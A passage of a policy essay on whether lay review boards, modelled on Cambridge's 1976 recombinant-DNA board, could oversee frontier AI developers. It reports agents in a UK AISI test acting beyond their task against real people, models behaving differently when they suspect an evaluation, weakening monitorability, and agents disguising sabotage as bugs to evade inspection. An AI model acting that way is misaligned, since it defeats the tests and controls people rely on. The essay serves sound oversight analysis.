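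OpenAI does not pay Transluce, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access, and OpenAI will decide how much to grant. Commercial biosafety committees have a similar problem. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

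### Who can say no

None of these evaluators can stop a company from training or releasing a model, but they can publish their findings or take their concerns to someone with more power. NPR reports that METR's published findings about Anthropic led some people to call for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and OpenAI has said that this committee can delay a release. The committee will see things that the public can't, but it belongs to the organisation under review.

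AI companies' published safety policies often don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure only what companies had written down, so a company that followed good practices without documenting them would score badly.

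Anthropic has another outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Existing trustees choose new ones. The first five included the head of a policy research institute, the heads of two global health organisations and only one full-time AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

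The original Trust therefore arguably counts as a lay body, because most of its members did not build or study AI models for a living. It also has more formal power than any of the evaluators, since a board can dismiss a chief executive or hold back a model. But this power is indirect, because trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model can be released long before they succeed. The Trust must be notified of some major corporate decisions, but it has no known right to approve or refuse a particular model. The trustees also do not answer to any city or electorate, so residents who thought they were too lenient could not remove them.

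No lay body is known to have reviewed a frontier model before its release. The participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* came closest, because their votes shaped how researchers trained a model, but it was a small research model and nobody asked them whether it was safe to release. Residents have formal seats on bodies that review police cameras and mouse experiments, while the reviewers with the most access to frontier AI are specialists whom the developers have invited.

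| Reviewer | Information | Competence | Authority | Independence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland's privacy commission (lay and local) | Reports from city departments | Good on local uses, weaker on software | Advises the council | Mayor and councillors nominate members | City departments only |
| Public panels (lay, rarely local) | Briefings and expert witnesses | Suited to questions of values, untested on model safety | Advice only | Often a random draw, but the sponsor sets the question | Sometimes several countries, but no particular model |
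| METR at Anthropic (specialist) | Close to that of internal risk staff | High, but methods are unsettled | Can publish, subject to redactions | Unpaid, with social ties and access that Anthropic controls | One company |
| OpenAI's four assessors (specialist) | Selected models, records and staff | High, but methods are unsettled | Can publish, subject to redactions and delays | OpenAI chooses them and controls access | Agreed projects at one company |
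| Long-Term Benefit Trust (arguably lay, not local) | Notice of some major decisions | Mostly from outside AI at the start | Elects a majority of the board | No financial stake, and trustees choose their successors | One company |

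## Whether the model transfers to frontier AI

In 2025 Cambridge held a town hall meeting about a future shaped by artificial intelligence. The next year Cambridge Day asked Bob Neer, who had helped to write the city's rules for biotechnology companies, whether residents could have a civil conversation today about the health risks of a complex new technology. "I don't see why not," he answered. He may well be right, but the Cambridge review board needed more than civility. The argument for copying it has four steps:

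1. In 1976 a lay board studied research whose dangers specialists disputed, and it wrote conditions that laboratories could follow and both camps could respect.
2. The board managed this partly because of the circumstances it worked in.
3. Specialists also dispute the dangers of frontier AI, and the circumstances are similar enough.
4. A lay board could therefore oversee frontier AI development.

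Most of the doubt is about step 3. Harvard's laboratory was in a fixed place, the people living near it were the most exposed, and its scientists could not easily move away. They proposed experiments before doing them and could wait for an answer. NIH had just published a scale of precautions. The science was fairly open, and the city had clear legal power over the research.

### Neighbours of a computer file

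An inspector could easily find a frontier developer, because its data centres are enormous and most of the people who decide what to train work in a few offices. Keeping a model in one place is much harder. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would fill two terabytes if each parameter took up two bytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could send that file to another continent in about 27 minutes.

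The people a model could harm don't have to live near it either. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as an attacker. In a few runs, the agents used that access to go beyond their task, and they could have affected anyone online.

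Someone who lives beside a developer's office therefore has little more reason to study its plans than someone in Lagos. The neighbours of Boston's high-containment laboratory fought it because they feared for their own families, and a city board for AI could not count on that motive. But a national board could more easily claim to represent the people at risk from AI than those at risk from the laboratory. If the danger from AI is spread across the whole country, a random sample of Americans represents the people at risk fairly well, whereas such a sample would have included hardly anyone from Roxbury, near the laboratory.

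AI companies have some reason not to move away, since many of their engineers and investors live around San Francisco. Biogen's private letters also show that a company may be bluffing when it mentions other cities. But a developer could escape a city board without relocating, by having a team in another office launch the same training run on the same distant computers. Cetus did something similar when it stayed in Berkeley and put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville.

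### What a board would be approving

A recombinant DNA proposal named the foreign DNA, the host and the vector, and reviewers could look up the precautions. In AI, the largest training runs and public releases resemble this. Developers plan those runs well in advance because they are so expensive, and a public release has a date.

Between those dates the work is much less orderly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly, and that future systems may learn continuously. Rules that use a fixed threshold to decide which models to cover also become outdated. Many such thresholds did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. Ball would instead regulate the company, including the models it uses only internally, its research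 practices and its safety procedures.

A lay board could follow this advice and approve a company's practices for a fixed period, but an approval broad enough to cover weekly changes could also cover a change that nobody on the board had imagined. Something similar happened in Boston, where the city had apparently approved coronavirus research without considering the chimeric virus.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic difficulty in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), arguing that a model's safety depends largely on how and where people use it. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. If they are right, nobody can grade a model's hazard the way NIH graded experiments with bird DNA. The objection is strong for misuse but weaker for the risk that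 a model will act against its developer, although even AISI's agents could reach real people only because of the access they had.

### No P3 for models

The Cambridge board could write "EK2" in a rule and every laboratory knew what it meant. AI companies have tried to build something comparable. In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels. Twelve companies have now published frameworks for handling catastrophic risks.

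A board that adopted one of these frameworks would struggle to say what the framework required. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve companies below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most companies promise only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate". Several measure their risk against that of competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without breaking their promises. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers not listed in advance.

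The companies could do better using existing methods. A company that adopted every competitor's best practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. A board could draw its conditions from those practices, much as the Cambridge members took their rules from other groups' reports.

NIH's levels were informed guesses too, but they were shared and backed by a federal agency. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that detailed rules for frontier AI would be premature because safety practices are still new and regulators know too little. It recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to keep systems safe and secure, then watching closely how companies apply them and writing more specific rules over time. It assumes that a regulator can judge whether a company's practices are adequate before it knows enough to write good rules.

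That assumption is plausible, and it strengthens the case for a lay board, which would also find it easier to question a plan than to write a technical standard. But principles are hard to enforce. A laboratory without an airlock had plainly broken the P3 rules, while a company accused of not being "safe and secure" can dispute the charge for months. Board members would need staff who know what competent practice looks like.

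### Seven months

Stopping a training run does less damage than stopping most laboratory work. Engineers can save a copy of the model and continue from it later, whereas stopping laboratory work can kill cultures. AISI has shown that people who work with frontier models can pause and resume. After the August incident, it suspended its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. By October 1 it could resume most of its evaluation work. Cambridge also paused work, added safeguards and then allowed work to resume in 1976 and 1977.

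But AISI had no customers to lose. Ball estimates that a capability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within a year. If the decline is steady, the cost would fall to 26 percent of the original during a seven-month moratorium like the one in Cambridge. If one developer paused alone for that long, many others could afford the capability it had stopped working on by the time it resumed.

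The pause would also protect the city less than Cambridge's did. When Tom Maniatis took his rabbit genes to Cold Spring Harbor, any danger from the experiment left Cambridge with him, but a model that a rival trains in Texas can still affect people in San Francisco.

### Secrecy, and models that suspect a test

AI companies publish long safety reports about their new models, so in some ways a board would have more to read at the start than the Cambridge members had, but the most useful evidence is often missing. Biologists wanted to publish their methods, whereas an AI developer that publishes its methods may lose its lead, and some details would help attackers. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, had to leave out most of its best evidence.

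A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and more access would not solve this problem. Evaluators often put a model in an invented situation to see whether it cheats, deceives or breaks out of its limits. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

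A model can notice that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where noticing did change its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's finding that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

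Without that estimate, a clean set of tests is very hard to interpret. Imagine a faulty model that misbehaves in half of the tests it takes at face value, and in none of the tests where suspicion puts it on its best behaviour. The chance that it passes ten tests in a row depends almost entirely on how often suspicion has this effect:

| Tests in which suspicion hides the fault | Chance of ten clean results |
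|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 43% | 3.5% |
| 96% | 82% |

In the top row, ten clean results would nearly prove that the model lacks this fault, but in the bottom row they would give a reviewer almost no information. The true effect may be smaller than either measured percentage, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

Specialists have to rely on the same test results as lay members, though they can also examine a model's internal activity or the reasoning it writes out as it works. Those methods may be getting less reliable too. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and assessed how oversight of AI was likely to change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent were weakening,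 some faster than the team had expected.

AI models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, a difficulty that *E. coli* K-12 never posed. A lay board for AI could raise the kind of doubt that some Cambridge members had about laboratory tests, by asking how a developer knows that its models would behave the same way when the stakes appear real. Even members who can't read code could learn something from a poor answer.

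### The power to refuse a data centre

Cities have one source of leverage over the AI industry because its computers need land, water and electricity. In August 2025 Tucson's council unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a proposed data centre, after residents objected to its demand for water and power. A year later such refusals were common. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reported that voters had favoured tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided by November 4.

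Councils have moved just as quickly, usually by halting applications while they write rules. In October, Milwaukee's council voted unanimously for a pause (Jannene, *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium*, 2026), and San Diego's did the same two weeks later (KPBS, *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers*, 2026). San Jose, in the middle of Silicon Valley, followed in November (Menconi, *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*, 2026). In Texas, Fort Worth took the first steps towards a 90-day halt that would begin in February 2027 (Lopez, *Data center moratorium takes first steps*, 2026). Denton's council voted 6–0 for a 90-day pause, and the state's governor-elect has promised a statewide moratorium (Focal News, *Denton Council Unanimously Backs 90-Day Pause on New Data Centers*, 2026).

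Some of these votes were purely preventive. Boise's council temporarily banned what the city's mayor calls "mega data centers" on November 10, when the city had no applications for them. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to the end of June 2027.

Of these cases, Memphis comes closest to frontier AI. CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* describes the city as a data-centre hotspot because of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. The council split 6–6 on a long moratorium in October, then passed a 135-day one by 7–5. The reasons listed in the city's draft law include electricity, backup generators, cooling equipment, water, sewage, traffic, lighting, vibration, noise and air quality, but none of them concerns what a model trained there could do.

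The omission makes legal sense. A city regulates land use to protect the people around a site, so a noise limit is easy to defend in court, while a condition about a model's behaviour would have little to do with the land. Such a condition would also be difficult to enforce, since an electricity meter doesn't show whether the computers are training a dangerous model or recommending films. The company that runs the building often doesn't train the model, and it may later rent the same machines to someone else.

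A council could still bargain with a developer in a hurry for a site. The developer might agree to brief residents on its safety tests or pay for an independent review, much as Biogen accepted inspections and fees. If enough cities refused, training might also become slower and more expensive everywhere. But a moratorium blocks data centers that store hospital records as well as those that train frontier models, and a single city's refusal mostly moves the project elsewhere. After Tucson refused Project Blue, its developer pursued it on land outside the city limits.

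### State laws and federal preemption

Cambridge could regulate recombinant DNA because no higher level of government had forbidden it. San Francisco has less freedom with frontier AI because a California law, SB 53, preempts local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The legislature would have to change that law before San Francisco could give a lay board power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

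SB 53 does make more information public. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only inside the company. The law also protects employees who report such dangers to the authorities, which would help someone in Ruth Hubbard's position today. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company that has promised only to "consider" a pause can keep that promise without pausing.

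New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. From January 2027, the version she agreed with legislators will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also creates a state office to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, defends the emphasis on disclosure because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get permission before it trains a model, so a lay board could review developers' documents but could not decide whether training goes ahead.

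The federal government may override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a pause on such laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. That December President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, telling officials to draft a federal law that would displace conflicting state laws. The order can direct federal agencies, but it is not a law passed by Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has fought each federal move since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the group's position that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state AI laws.

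Congress can override state AI laws, and members have offered two bills. A draft from June 2026 would block state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July some of the same legislators introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the act's sponsors want uniform national standards rather than a patchwork of state rules. Neither bill seems to have become law by early December. Cities get their powers from their states, so a federal law that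 stopped a state from regulating AI development would almost certainly stop its cities too.

The executive order treats data centres differently. Commersant's *Trump signs executive order to combat state AI regulation* quotes a clause that bars officials from proposing to override lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", except through general permitting reforms. Center for American Progress' *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* argues that the order does not honour the administration's promise to exempt such laws. If officials keep that promise, local governments will still be able to refuse a data centre, but they will lose any say over how its computers are used.

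### A city board reviews automated research

Suppose California dropped its ban on local rules, and San Francisco created a board of nine residents with two technical staff. Suppose a developer then asked the board for permission to let its models run most of its AI research. To build their own successor, the models would propose experiments, write the code, run it and decide what to try next. Employees would read summaries and approve the most expensive runs.

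The company's head of research files the application. The board receives the safety framework, test results for the current models, a year of incident reports, a plan for monitoring the agents and a partly redacted review by an outside evaluator. Members won't follow all of it, but they can ask which result would make the company stop and who has the authority to stop it. They can also invite critics to argue the other side, as the Cambridge board did at its mock trial.

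They could then approve the plan on conditions that a lay person can understand:

- A named employee has to approve any change to the agents' internet access or to the system that monitors them.
- The agents work on isolated computers and under live monitoring, and the company can't drop one safeguard because it trusts the other.
- The company reports any unauthorised action by an agent within 24 hours.
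- Employees can speak to the board in private.
- The approval ends after six months, or earlier if a new model takes over the research.

The second condition copies the reasoning behind the Cambridge rule on weakened hosts.

A city inspector would check compliance by reading records of what the agents did. If they run 2,000 experiments a day and each record takes five minutes to read, reading everything would take 21 people working full time. An inspector who reads 50 at random needs about four hours. If one experiment in a thousand breaks the conditions, the inspector has a 5 percent chance of drawing at least one of these on a given day and a 78 percent chance over thirty days.

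So sampling could work if the inspector can recognise a violation. That is doubtful, because an agent can disguise sabotage of an experiment as an ordinary bug, and agents may have written the records too. The computers are probably in another state, where the inspector has no right of entry. A new model may also arrive after five weeks, which would end the approval early. The company will then ask for temporary permission while the board schedules a hearing, and members will be under great pressure to agree.

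Refusing the application would achieve even less. The developer could direct the same research from an office in another city, and its competitors would continue their own work. The board could improve the plan if the company cooperated, but it would have little power to compel it.

### A national jury with its own engineers

No one seems to have published a detailed plan for a lay jury with power over a frontier developer, so these details are invented too. Congress sets up a federal agency with sixty engineers, and the developer files the same application with it. The agency's staff can see the unredacted evidence, visit any data centre in the country and question employees. The staff report to a jury of 24 people, drawn by lot and paid for a month's work. An advocate with a separate budget argues against the company.

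This design removes the problems caused by a city board's authority ending at the city line. Every American developer faces the same conditions, so a developer that has to wait does not fall behind its domestic competitors. The agency can also hire people who would recognise a sabotaged experiment, if it pays them enough.

The jury should decide how much risk is acceptable, which the companies' frameworks mostly leave open. It should not try to approve each model, because several updates could arrive during a single hearing. Engineers would estimate the yearly chance that a developer loses control of a model doing its research. The jurors would then decide, without needing to understand code, how high that chance may be before the work has to stop.

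The estimate will be poor. Suppose the engineers can say only that the chance lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, and the jury's limit is 1 in 10,000. Because the limit falls inside that range, the jurors also have to decide who should bear the burden of proof. If the company bears it, the research is paused until better evidence brings the top of the range below the limit, whereas if the public bears it, the research continues until someone shows that the danger exceeds the limit. The Cambridge board put the burden on Harvard and MIT.

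A jury like this would depend heavily on its staff, who choose what it reads and how to phrase the question. The advocate and the other safeguards against capture would help limit the staff's influence. The design does not cover developers in other countries or models that anyone can already download.

Ball's proposal is the closest published rival. Government would license several private bodies to certify developers, and developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition among the certifiers might produce better methods than a single agency would. It also risks the conflict of interest that critics see in commercial biosafety committees, although Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. A jury could add another safeguard by setting the risk limit that every certifier must apply.

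### Two seats inside the company

Companies could involve lay people much sooner by appointing them to internal safety committees. Suppose two of the nine members of a developer's committee are residents with no other tie to the company. When the research team submits its plan for automated research, the residents read the same unredacted papers as the other members and can object before anyone has built the system. The committee might take a week to decide, and its conditions apply in every office and data centre the company has.

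This design is better than the other two on information and speed but the worst on authority. The employees can outvote the residents seven to two, and the company's own auditors, if it has any for this, check whether anyone follows the conditions. The company also chooses the residents and can require them to stay silent, so if they object that the monitoring is too weak and lose the vote, the public may never find out.

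The experience of biosafety committees suggests a few changes. A state office, a lottery or some other process outside the company should choose the two members. The members should have the right to consult an engineer whom the company does not employ, to delay a plan by two weeks, and to send regulators a written dissent with the technical secrets intact. The delay would do the company little harm and would give officials a chance to read the objection before the models started work.
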